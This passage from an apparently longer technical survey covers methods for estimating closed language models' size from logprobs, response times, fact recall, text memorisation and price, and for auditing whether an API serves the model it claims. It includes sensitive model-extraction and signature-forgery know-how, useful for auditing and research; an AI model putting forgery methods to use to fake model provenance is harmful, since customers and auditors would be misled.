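At the largest budget, each request used about 40 tokens, one of which was output, so the median budget corresponds to about 10 billion requests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, lists prices for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 of $25 per million output tokens, $6.25 per million input tokens that the service stores for reuse, and $0.50 per million when it reuses them. At the first two rates, the width estimate would cost about $2.7 million. If the user could pay the lowest rate for all the input, it would still cost about $445,000. These prices give only a rough sense of scale, because the method also needs logprobs, which Anthropic is not known to offer.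 OpenAI charges 30% less for requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% less for those that can wait up to eight, but a 40% discount on the higher figure would still leave about $1.6 million.

The requests would take almost four months at 1,000 per second. A provider could also easily notice a customer who sent thousands of meaningless prompts hundreds of thousands of times each.

Some commercial models meet the conditions. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed that they could get 20 logprobs per token from GPT-4.1 nano. A participant in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* still got some from GPT-5.1. But GPT-6 Astra doesn't support logprobs or temperature changes, so the width method doesn't apply to it.

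Measuring response times is much cheaper. Ellis and colleagues used a budget of 10 million tokens, which would cost about $63 at $6.25 per million. Using more tokens made little difference to the accuracy for larger models.

### Response times on commercial services

Ellis and colleagues ran each model on a single graphics processor (GPU) that they controlled, one request at a time. A company may spread a model across many GPUs, which would shorten the response time and lead the timing formula to underestimate the number of layers.

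When they calibrated on one type of GPU and measured on another, the average error stayed at about 50%. But to convert between the two, they timed a set of models on the second GPU and compared their average slope with that of the reference set. This measures a model's depth relative to others on the same platform. If all of a provider's models were twice as deep as the reference models, the estimates would be half the true depths.

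Epoch AI's measurements of live services provide a check on the formula's main assumption. Epoch AI measured the time to the first token for prompts of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, then fitted a curve with a constant and terms proportional to prompt length and to its square. The last column of the table divides the linear coefficient by the quadratic one, which gives the prompt length at which the two terms are equal.

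| Model | Linear term (seconds per million tokens) | Quadratic term (seconds per million tokens squared) | Length at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.5 | 8.0 | 0.69 million tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.6 | 10.4 | 1.11 million tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.5 | 11.6 | 1.76 million tokens |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.1 | −0.2 | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.4 | 1.6 (uncertain) | Unclear |

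For Claude Sonnet 5, response time rose almost linearly. NightVision's formula has only the quadratic term, so a quadratic coefficient of about zero would imply that the model has no layers. Epoch AI attributes the near-linear rise to the Claude models relying much less on full attention, which compares each token with all earlier ones. Some open models use full attention in only one layer out of four, and others compare each token only with those within a limited distance before it. Ellis and colleagues had already seen the Qwen 3.5 family depart from their fitted line for this reason.

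The GPT models do have a clear quadratic term, but the formula doesn't describe them well either, because it assumes that attention takes most of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the linear term is still larger at the longest prompt they accept, about 1.05 million tokens. GPT-5.6 Terra reaches the crossover at 690,000 tokens. With the default ratios, the crossover should come at about 3.9 times the width, so Terra would have to be about 177,000 wide, 43 times as wide as Llama 3 8B. Terra is far more likely to depart from the standard recipe.

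Model updates cause a similar problem. Between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, the quadratic coefficient fell by 59%. If the width and hardware stayed the same, the formula would suggest that OpenAI had removed 59% of the layers. A change to the attention mechanism or the serving system seems more plausible, but response times alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Outsiders can measure how response time grows on a live service, even though queues and routing can delay requests. Epoch AI estimated Terra's quadratic coefficient to within about 15% from only 72 requests. It got much steadier times for Claude when all its prompts began with the same stored text. The result for Opus was too noisy to rule out a modest quadratic term. Converting the growth in response time into depth also requires knowing the design of the attention layers.

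### Generation speed as evidence of size

The time between output tokens also gives information about a model's size. To generate a token, a GPU normally has to read all the weights the token uses from memory. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the minimum time per token on one GPU as $pP/B$, where $p$ is the number of bytes per weight, $P$ is the number of weights read, and $B$ is the memory bandwidth. An 8-billion-parameter model with two bytes per weight would need at least 4.8 milliseconds per token on a GPU that reads 3.3 terabytes per second.

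Measurements in *HARISSA* (2026) roughly fit this. On one GPU, Qwen 3.5 9B took 3.8 times as long per generated token as Qwen 3.5 2B, which has about a quarter as many parameters. Prefill took only 2.4 times as long.

The relation is weaker for models spread over several GPUs, which must exchange results in every layer. If $c$ is the total time these exchanges take with the smallest possible delays, the minimum time per token becomes

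$$3\,c^{2/3}\left(\frac{pP}{B}\right)^{1/3} - 2c.$$

If the depth stayed the same, eight times as many parameters would then raise the minimum time by a factor of 2 to 4. But $c$ grows with the number of layers, so a deep model and a larger, shallower one could run at the same speed. A provider may also run a model below its top speed to save money.

In *Leaky Language Models*, Majidi, Mireshghallah and Taram (2026) tried to infer a model's design from its response times. They modeled in detail how long NVIDIA GPUs take to generate tokens, then searched for combinations of depth, width and number of attention heads that matched the measured times. For Llama models, whose design is public and conventional, a nearly correct combination was among their ten best guesses more than 90% of the time. This shortlist is useful, but a user would need other evidence to choose from it.

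Their method also detects some of the techniques providers use to speed up models. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, an article with the same title as the 2025 paper, this can up to double a model's speed. Someone who didn't know about the draft model could therefore mistake a large model for a much smaller one. Majidi and colleagues report that Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 uses speculative decoding, with a draft model that handles about 128,000 tokens of context.

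Models of similar size can also differ in their timing. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (2025) found that small models produced distinct patterns of delays even when they generated identical tokens on the same GPU. The patterns depended on the architecture, size and hardware together, so they are better suited to recognising a known model than to measuring an unknown one.

Some public estimates of the size of commercial models are nevertheless based partly on speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used speed and price to guess that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had around 400 billion parameters, but called its figures for closed models "rather uncertain".

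## Estimating parameter count from what a model remembers and what it costs

Quizzing a mixture-of-experts model on obscure facts might help a user estimate its total size, which its width and response times don't reveal. The model can store facts in all of its experts, and a model that recalls many obscure facts must have enough weights to hold them. The quiz requires only text answers, so it can work on models such as GPT-6 Astra that return no logprobs.

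### How many facts a weight can hold

The argument starts from the amount of information in a fact. If a university could have opened in any of about 500 years, it takes 9 bits to specify the right one, because $2^9 = 512$. Nothing else the model knows implies the year, so the weights have to store those bits. If each weight can hold at most $b$ bits, a model that has memorised $F$ facts of $s$ bits each needs

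$$N \ge \frac{Fs}{b}$$

weights. At 2 bits per weight, a million founding years need at least 4.5 million weights.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) takes its limit on how much a model can store from earlier experiments. In experiments with synthetic facts, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2025) found that transformers store about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. Lu and colleagues (2024) found that the number of facts a model can memorise grows in proportion to its size. They estimated that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

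These are limits under favourable training. A commercial model also uses its weights for grammar, reasoning and code, and an obscure fact may appear only once or twice in its training data.

The limit is also far too loose to give an estimate alone. Li's test has 1,400 questions, and at 9 bits per answer, a model could store every answer in about 6,300 weights. To estimate parameter counts in the billions from this test, Li has to assume that the questions are a fair sample of what models know and that models of the same size learn similar amounts.

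### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 each by asking them to six reference models of increasing size. A question goes in tier 4, for example, if Qwen 3 235B answers it correctly but Qwen 3 32B doesn't. He dropped questions that a smaller model got right but a larger one got wrong.

| Tier | Smallest reference model that answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | The capital of Norway |
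| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | The year of the Battle of Hastings |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | The year Lawrence Heritage State Park was founded |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) | The year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | The year the Museu da Misericórdia was founded |
| 7 | None | The country in which Tadekho Hill lies |

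GPT-5 wrote many of the easy questions. About 82% of its suggestions fell into the first two tiers, no matter how obscure Li asked them to be, so for the harder tiers he used Wikidata and the publication records of computer scientists. The questions about scientists ask for a person's research field and for one paper, system, institution or co-author, so a lucky guess at the field earns only half a point.

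In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. A model's overall score $A$ was the average of its seven tier scores. Li compared the scores of 89 open models with their known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted the line

$$A = 0.147\,\log_{10} N + 0.132,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 14.7 percentage points.

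Part of this pattern comes from how Li built the tiers. By definition, the smallest reference model can answer one tier out of seven, the next can answer two, and so on. Kimi K2.5 is 2,000 times as large as Qwen 2.5 0.5B and can answer five tiers instead of one, or about 17 points more per tenfold increase in size. The slope is therefore weak evidence for the theory. Dozens of other models, from many developers, also fall close to the same line, which is more informative.

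### From a score to a size

To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solves the equation for $N$:

$$\hat N = 10^{(A - 0.132)/0.147}.$$

GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%. Subtracting 0.132 from 0.719 and dividing by 0.147 gives 3.99, so the estimate is $10^{3.99}$ billion, or about 9.8 trillion parameters. (Li's published figure is 9.7 trillion, and rounding accounts for the difference.)

Because the score is in the exponent, each extra percentage point multiplies the estimate by 1.17. A score of 76.9% would give 21.5 trillion parameters, and 66.9% would give 4.5 trillion. Correcting a mistake moves a question's score from −1 to 1, so about 31 corrected mistakes out of 1,400 questions would double the estimate.

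### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The 9.7 trillion figure spread quickly on social media. *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduced it from Li's code and found two serious problems.

The paper stated that tier scores could be negative, but the code replaced every negative score with zero. Suppose a small model gets 10 of the 200 questions in a tier right, gets 130 wrong and refuses 60. Its score for the tier should be −0.6. Counting it as 0 raises the model's overall score by almost 9 points. Small models gained most from this because they guess wrongly more often, so the fitted line became flatter. On a flatter line, the same difference in score implies a larger difference in size.

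The other problem was that 131 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Most were about a researcher who shared a name with another researcher. One of the others was about the highest peak in Bangladesh, and newer surveys have changed the answer.

With both problems fixed, a tenfold increase in size corresponded to 28 more points, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.5 trillion. The estimate for Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, fell from 3.1 trillion to 680 billion. But the open models now fitted the line less well. The share of the variation in scores that size explains ($R^2$) fell from 0.917 to 0.815, and the 90% interval widened from a factor of 3 either way to a factor of 5.7. Sturb and LawrenceC warned readers not to treat 1.5 trillion as the model's true size, and took the drop in the estimate as evidence that the method was unreliable.

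Removing the floor made the code match the text, but it didn't clearly improve the scoring. Any penalty for wrong answers is arbitrary, and the version with the floor predicted the sizes of open models more accurately.

In a reply under the post, Li accepted the criticism. He said he had made the paper with coding agents in about four days, without review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. He also listed ten combinations of settings, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters.

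Li had picked the published settings because they fit open models well, but his list shows that a good fit isn't enough, because which setting fits better depends on the models used for calibration. With a penalty of 0.5 for each wrong answer, a calibration on all open models fit better with the floor and gave an estimate of 8.3 trillion parameters, while one on mixture-of-experts models alone fit better without the floor and gave 4.2 trillion.

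The revised paper drops the penalty, so no score can be negative and the floor has no effect. Li also removed 89 questions and calibrated on 93 open models. The fitted line became $A = 0.159\log_{10}N + 0.242$, with an $R^2$ of 0.910. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of 3.

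GPT-5.5 now scores 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The interval reflects how far open models scatter around the line, but not uncertainty about the scoring rule. It also assumes the line continues well beyond 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of the largest open model. In the revised paper's appendix, scoring with a penalty of 2 and no floor puts GPT-5.5 at 972 billion, outside the interval, though this rule also fits the open models much worse.

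### What held up, and what distorts the score

The relation between size and recall in open models still holds after the dispute, as does the finding that total parameters predict recall better than active parameters in mixture-of-experts models. Across 41 such models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters explain 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that this comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the active counts lie between 10 and 40 billion and so can't explain much variation. In the first version's leave-one-out test, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones. A quiz can therefore provide information about the experts that a token skips.

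Recall at a given size has also barely changed over time. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that recall at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models of a fixed size improved by about 2 points per month. Older open models can therefore help calibrate the recall test for a new closed model, but a science exam calibrated the same way would make the new model look larger than it is.

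Refusals distort the estimates more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, which the revised formula converts to 1.1 trillion parameters. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, which converts to 49 billion. Anthropic is unlikely to have made the model 22 times smaller. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier-5 questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 15%, so most of the drop in score probably comes from refusals. Removing the penalty for wrong answers makes this problem worse, because a refusal now scores no better than a wrong guess.

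Li therefore describes his estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. They could still be too high, since the method also overestimates some open models. It put Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size.

Reasoning can change the score even when the weights stay the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it reasoned before answering, enough to multiply its estimated parameter count by 12. The average gain over 30 models was 2.3 points, and some models scored lower with reasoning. Li reports whichever score is higher.

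Future models may also train on the questions. The paper announces the release of the full set but says elsewhere that it should stay private. A model would need only a few thousand weights to store every answer, but the formula would then estimate that it has 58 trillion parameters.

### Completing famous texts

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) tests how well models remember texts that nearly all of them must have seen, rather than obscure facts. He gave models fragments of 4 to 24 words from 37 works, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. Larger models usually did better.

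For each text and each of six fragment lengths, Nikolić used 100 fragments and five prompts, and counted an answer as correct if any prompt produced the right word. To separate memory from general skill at predicting text, he also measured accuracy on four obscure works and subtracted it from the accuracy on the other texts. He kept both the original and the adjusted accuracies, giving 444 numbers per model from 123,000 prompts.

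He then used principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted combination of measurements on which the models differ most. This reduces the 444 numbers to a single score, $z$. The technique doesn't use the models' sizes, so $z$ tracks size only if size is the main reason that the models' accuracies differ. For 19 open models without experts (dense models), with 8 to 405 billion parameters, it did. The fitted curve was

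$$\hat N = 41.18\,e^{0.62z},$$

again in billions, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. A model with $z = 2$ would have an estimated 142 billion parameters. In the leave-one-out test, every estimate was between half and twice the true size, so Nikolić halves his estimates to get lower bounds.

Nikolić gets another lower bound by comparing the target with each of the 19 dense models. If the target is significantly more accurate than a dense model, he infers that it is also larger. To illustrate the significance test, suppose the target's accuracy is 4 points higher on one text, 3 points higher on another and 1 point lower on a third, for a total of 6. If neither model were really better, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. Two of the eight possible combinations of signs give a total of 6 or more, so chance alone would produce such a result a quarter of the time. With 37 texts,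 the test is much more sensitive.

Among the dense models, about 9% of such inferences were wrong. The final bound is more likely to be wrong, because it is the size of the largest model, out of the 19, that the target beats, and one wrong inference can make it too high. Nikolić reports this bound or half the curve's estimate, whichever is larger.

### Tests on mixture-of-experts models

Nikolić calculated lower bounds on the parameter counts of 16 open mixture-of-experts models and reports that all 16 were below the true size. One of these results is doubtful. He gives WizardLM-2 8x22B a bound of 151 billion parameters and lists its size as 176 billion, which is 8 times 22 billion. But this model is a version of Mixtral 8x22B, whose experts share some of their weights, and its developer, Mistral, gives the total as 141 billion, so the bound is too high.

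The curve's estimate for the same model, before halving, was 302 billion parameters. Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't remember more than a dense model with the same total parameter count, so the estimate should never exceed the true size. This estimate exceeds even his own figure for the model's size, 176 billion.

The other 15 bounds were valid but loose, ranging from 11% to 60% of the true size. MiMo-V2-Pro, for example, has 1 trillion parameters, but its bound was 111 billion. The ratio varies too much for an outsider to convert a bound into an estimate.

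This limits what the results for 21 closed models can show. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest lower bound, at 433 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both have bounds of 405 billion, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have bounds of 111 billion. The three OpenAI models share a bound because each beat Command A, a dense model with 111 billion parameters, and none had a higher bound from another comparison or from the curve. These lower bounds can't show whether OpenAI has stopped increasing the size of its models, as Nikolić suggests it may have. If the bounds for the three models were as loose as those for the open models, their true sizes could be anywhere from 185 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

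The method also depends on models having seen the texts about equally often. As evidence, Nikolić shows that ranking the 37 texts by how easy they are to complete gives similar results for different models. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure works. But the rankings could also be similar because some texts are more repetitive than others, and a ranking of only four obscure works is bound to be erratic.

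Finally, the user must be able to turn reasoning off, which rules out GPT-6 Astra. Li's questions don't have this restriction.

### Where the two memory tests disagree

The two methods can be compared on closed models that both researchers tested.

| Model | Estimate from obscure facts (90% interval) | Estimate from famous texts | Lower bound from famous texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1 trillion) | 866 billion | 433 billion |
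| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion (0.24–2.5 trillion) | 563 billion | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (0.33–3.4 trillion) | 163 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (0.68–6.9 trillion) | 122 billion | 111 billion |

No lower bound contradicts an estimate from obscure facts, but the two tests rank the models differently. GPT-4.1 is estimated to be larger than Claude Opus 4.6 in the test on obscure facts, while the test on famous texts puts Opus at seven times the size of GPT-4.1.

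Willingness to guess explains part of this. When GPT-4.1 didn't know an obscure fact, it gave a wrong answer 98–99% of the time instead of refusing, so its score also includes any lucky guesses. Claude models refused far more often. In Li's appendix, a penalty of 1 for wrong answers (with the floor) lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1 from 2.2 to 1.2 trillion parameters and raises the one for the later Claude Opus 4.7 from 538 billion to 1.2 trillion. The lower estimate for GPT-4.1 is still ten times the one from famous texts. GPT-4.1 could be a mixture-of-experts model whose size the famous-text method underestimates, as it did for MiMo-V2-Pro.

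### Estimates from price

Larger models cost more to run, so their prices might also indicate their size. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, found that the correlation between the size of open models and the price of their input tokens was 0.38 for models from 2024 and 0.80 for models from 2026. For each year, they fitted a curve in which price rises more slowly than size, then used the curves to estimate the sizes of closed models.

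The published estimates imply that, in the 2026 curve, estimated size grows roughly with the square of the price. GPT-5.4 costs $2.50 per million input tokens and is estimated at 11.5 trillion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 costs twice as much and is estimated to be four times as large, at 45.9 trillion, with an interval of 14 to 150 trillion.

Squaring the price also squares any difference in profit margin. If Anthropic's price were four times what a company hosting open models would charge for a model of the same size, the estimate for Opus would be 16 times too high, and the corrected figure would be 2.9 trillion. Several companies can host the same open model and compete on price, but a closed model has few sellers. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), many closed models probably sell at a substantial mark-up. It also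 found that prices for the same model often differ tenfold between providers, which would produce a hundredfold difference in estimated size on the 2026 curve.

The choice of curve also affects the estimate. GPT-5.2 costs less than GPT-5.4, but Premoli and colleagues put it at 74 trillion parameters, more than six times their estimate for GPT-5.4, because they used the curve for 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro costs 12 times as much as the ordinary version, which gives an estimate of about 145,000 trillion. They reject that figure as outside the method's range and suggest that the price includes a premium. The Pro version scored only 0.8 points higher than the ordinary one on Li's questions, so the higher price probably pays for more computation per answer rather than more weights.

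### Estimates from price and speed together

Price is more informative when combined with speed. A provider can generate tokens for many users at once, so the hardware reads the weights from memory once for the whole group. Larger groups lower the cost of each token but slow down each user's answer. *Inference economics of language models* calculates the best trade-off between cost and speed for a model of known size, given the speed of the chips, their memory and the network between them. An outsider can work backwards by looking for a model size that would make the observed speed and price possible.

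Epoch AI used this approach to estimate the size of GPT-4o. To comfortably produce more than 100 tokens per second at OpenAI's price, GPT-4o would have to be about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters. The estimate depends on how much OpenAI charges above its costs, and Epoch AI warned that it could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.

The provider's hardware, group sizes and numerical precision all affect the result, and outsiders can't observe them directly. Recall doesn't depend on the hardware or group size, so Li presents his test as an alternative, but his interval is wider than the error Epoch AI allowed for.

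### The estimates side by side

Claude Opus 4.6 has estimates from both memory tests and from price. GPT-4o has one from speed.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts, first version | 5.3 trillion (1.8–15.8) | 720 billion |
| Obscure facts, LessWrong corrections | 1.4 trillion (0.25–8.0) | No published figure |
| Obscure facts, revised version | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1) | 390 billion (calculated from its score of 65.4%) |
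| Famous texts | At least 433 billion | At least 111 billion |
| Price | 45.9 trillion (14–150) | No published figure |
| Speed and price | No published figure | 200 billion (100–400) |

For Opus, the price estimate is clearly an outlier. Even the low end of its interval is almost three times the high end of the revised interval from obscure facts. The corrected and revised estimates from obscure facts nearly agree, but they are based on largely the same questions, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one.

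The estimates for GPT-4o are easier to reconcile. The estimate of 200 billion parameters is above the lower bound from famous texts and within a factor of 3.2 of the 390 billion estimate. But the methods give different sizes for GPT-4o relative to GPT-4. By Epoch AI's argument, GPT-4o is an eighth the size of GPT-4. GPT-4 scored only 3.2 points higher than GPT-4o on Li's questions, which would make GPT-4o about 63% as large.

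None of these works reports a developer confirming an estimate of a closed model's parameter count. By contrast, OpenAI checked all five widths that Carlini and colleagues measured in 2024. The parameter estimates rest on tests with open models, the largest of which has about a third as many parameters as Li currently estimates for GPT-5.5.

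## Identifying which model is answering

The estimates of width, depth and size above assume that an endpoint serves the model it names, but nothing guarantees this. A provider could save money by advertising Llama 3.1 405B and running the 70B version, or by running the right model with its weights rounded to 8 bits. Customers would still see plausible answers. Resellers that pass requests to other companies' models have the same opportunity.

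A model's answer when asked its name is weak evidence of which model it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four open models about their identity 500 times each. The models gave at most a family and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. Their answers about their own parameter count or precision were right less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction beginning "You are LLaMA" usually made Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models answer that they were Llama.

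Exam scores are not much better for identifying which model is answering. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 77.8% after compression to 8 bits. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the compressed version scored higher. A provider could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the real model.

More informative methods compare the endpoint's outputs with those of a trusted copy of the model, called the reference. The strongest of these, like the strongest methods for measuring width, need full logits or logprobs.

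### Checking an output against a model's image

With full logits, a user can check whether an output lies in a known model's image. In the four-token model from the earlier sections, every output satisfies $z_3 = z_1 + z_2$ and $z_4 = z_1 - z_2$. The list (2, 1, 3, 1) satisfies both equations, but (2, 1, 3, 2) fails the second, so it must come from another model. For a real model, the user finds the linear combination of its known outputs closest to the new output. If the new output lies in the image, the distance between the two is zero apart from rounding errors.

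In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues tested this check on Pythia-70m, a small research model whose developers published checkpoints (copies saved during training). An output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 fit the image of that checkpoint (the set of outputs it can produce) and no other, including those saved just before and after it. The check doesn't require the prompt, so a provider can't defeat it by adding secret instructions.

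A match is therefore strong evidence of the source if nobody had a reason to fake it. A mismatch is weaker evidence of a different source, because a provider could move the image by training an open model a little further (fine-tuning it), then pass the result off as its own work.

A match is also easy to fake. Anyone who has collected enough outputs to know the image can write new lists that satisfy its equations. In the toy model, a forger could choose 5 and 1 for the first two logits and fill in 6 and 4 for the others. This list would pass the check even if the model never produced it.

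### A signature that is harder to forge

A user can expose the forgery by checking whether the output also lies on the model's ellipsoid, which exists because normalisation fixes the length of the hidden state. Suppose the toy model scales every hidden state to length $\sqrt2$. The hidden state (1.4, 0.2) has this length and gives the logits (1.4, 0.2, 1.6, 1.2). Someone who knows $W$ can recover the hidden state from the logits and check its length. The forged logits give the hidden state (5, 1), which has length about 5.10, so they lie in the image but not on the ellipsoid.

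Finlayson and colleagues tested this signature in 2025 on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss. They first forged the linear signature by moving each model's outputs into the images of the other models while changing the probabilities as little as possible. The true source was still the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The method also distinguished the final Olmo 2 model from the checkpoint saved just before it. It needs only one full output, whereas methods based on text need many answers.

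A forger using known methods would first have to reconstruct the ellipsoid, which is impractical for a large model. The paper therefore proposes using the ellipsoid as a secret key. A developer would share it with a trusted third party, perhaps because the law required it. If a customer sued over a harmful answer and the developer denied producing it, the third party could check the saved logprobs against the ellipsoid.

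The check covers only one token at a time. A forger could save many genuine outputs and arrange them so that their most likely tokens spelled out a sentence the model never wrote. As a defence, the developer could keep a database of every output, though this might be too expensive. The third party could also use a program that reconstructs a prompt from logprobs, since outputs from unrelated prompts wouldn't fit together.

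Very few people could run the ellipsoid check today, because it requires the final layer's parameters and logprobs for thousands of tokens, and most APIs that return logprobs give at most 20. Open models have public parameters, but a dishonest host could therefore run a small model and use the large model's final layer to compute logprobs that lie on the right ellipsoid. The signature is hard to forge only while the final layer is secret, and then only the developer and those it trusts can check it. A provider can also erase the signature by altering the logprobs before returning them.

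If an API returns a few logprobs from an open model, the user can run the same model and compare the values. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software-only check, because even compression changes the logprobs. But they found that logprobs also differ slightly when identical models run on different GPUs or serving programs, and they conclude that the check isn't accurate enough yet. It also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

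### Comparing samples of text

Most users see only a model's text, and even at temperature 0 they can't identify the model by checking whether its answers are identical to those of a known copy. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B at several hosting services, the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies. They attribute this to differences in hardware and software, which can change one token and therefore everything after it.

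Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares how similar answers are within each set and between the sets. If $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the reference, and $u$ and $u'$ are answers from the endpoint, then

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(u, u')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, u)].$$

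Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt, and $k$ measures the similarity of a pair. The Hamming kernel, which worked best, counts the positions where both answers have the same token.

Suppose the prompt is "The ferry leaves at". The reference completions are "noon today" and "noon sharp", and the endpoint completions are "six today" and "six sharp". The two completions within each set agree at one position. Across the sets, two of the four pairs agree at one position and the others at none, for an average of 0.5. The estimated MMD is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 1$. If both sets came from the same distribution, the estimate would be zero on average.

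To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the user can shuffle the answers between the sets and recalculate the MMD. In the example, there are three ways to divide the four answers into pairs, and two of them give an MMD of 1, so four answers are far too few to show a difference.

The test works well with more answers. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article, and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt. They compared five open models with compressed copies and with copies that carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test distinguished entirely different models every time, except for pairs within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

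### Testing commercial hosts of Llama

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. They counted an endpoint as a failure only if its answers differed from those of the published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four from Perplexity and three of the four from Amazon. Each test cost less than a dollar, even on the most expensive endpoint.

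The failures don't show that these companies served the wrong model. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but the sampling temperature may explain the difference. When asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, the reference model varied the publication details, while all three of Perplexity's published answers gave the same publisher and year. The right model would behave this way if Perplexity sampled its tokens at a lower temperature than the user had requested.

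A pass is also ambiguous. Together AI disclosed that it used quantisation, which normally changes a model's answers, yet all its endpoints passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper states that the company didn't see the work before publication.)

### A cheaper test with short answers

A two-sample test can work with short answers. When asked to pick a random number or colour, models have strong and distinctive preferences. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) send five such prompts 50 times each. They compare the answer counts with those from 1,000 stored answers per prompt, collected from a trusted endpoint. This is usually the developer's own API, so the method also works on closed models.

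Suppose the reference chose blue 700 times, red 200 times and green 100 times, while the suspect endpoint chose them 20, 20 and 10 times. If both served the same model, the suspect should have chosen blue about 34 times, red about 10 times and green about 5 times. A chi-squared test squares each gap between the actual and expected counts, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results, giving 19.9. Chance alone would produce a value this high about once in 20,000 audits.

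The results for the $J$ prompts are then combined. If $p_j$ is the probability of getting a difference at least as large by chance on prompt $j$, the combined statistic and probability are

$$T = \frac1J \sum_{j=1}^{J} \tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12 - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \tfrac12 - \tfrac1\pi \arctan T.$$

The tangent is zero when $p_j$ is 0.5 and grows rapidly as $p_j$ approaches zero, so one revealing prompt is enough to distinguish the two models even if the other four don't. If those four each gave 0.5, they would add nothing to the sum. The method treats any $p_j$ below 0.0001 as 0.0001, so the colour prompt would contribute about 3,183, making $T$ about 637 and $p$ about 0.0005.

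Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with each model posing as each of the others. They measured the accuracy of the verdicts for four of the claimed models, and it was more than 99.5% with 250 requests. Each audit of these models cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, not counting the stored reference answers. Even in the hardest case, Tencent's Hy3 posing as GLM-5.3, the average $p$ was only about 0.005.

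These tests replaced one named model with another and didn't include compressed copies. The method can also reject an endpoint that serves the right model, because a small change to the settings altered some models' answers enough to cause a rejection.

### Fingerprints that name a model

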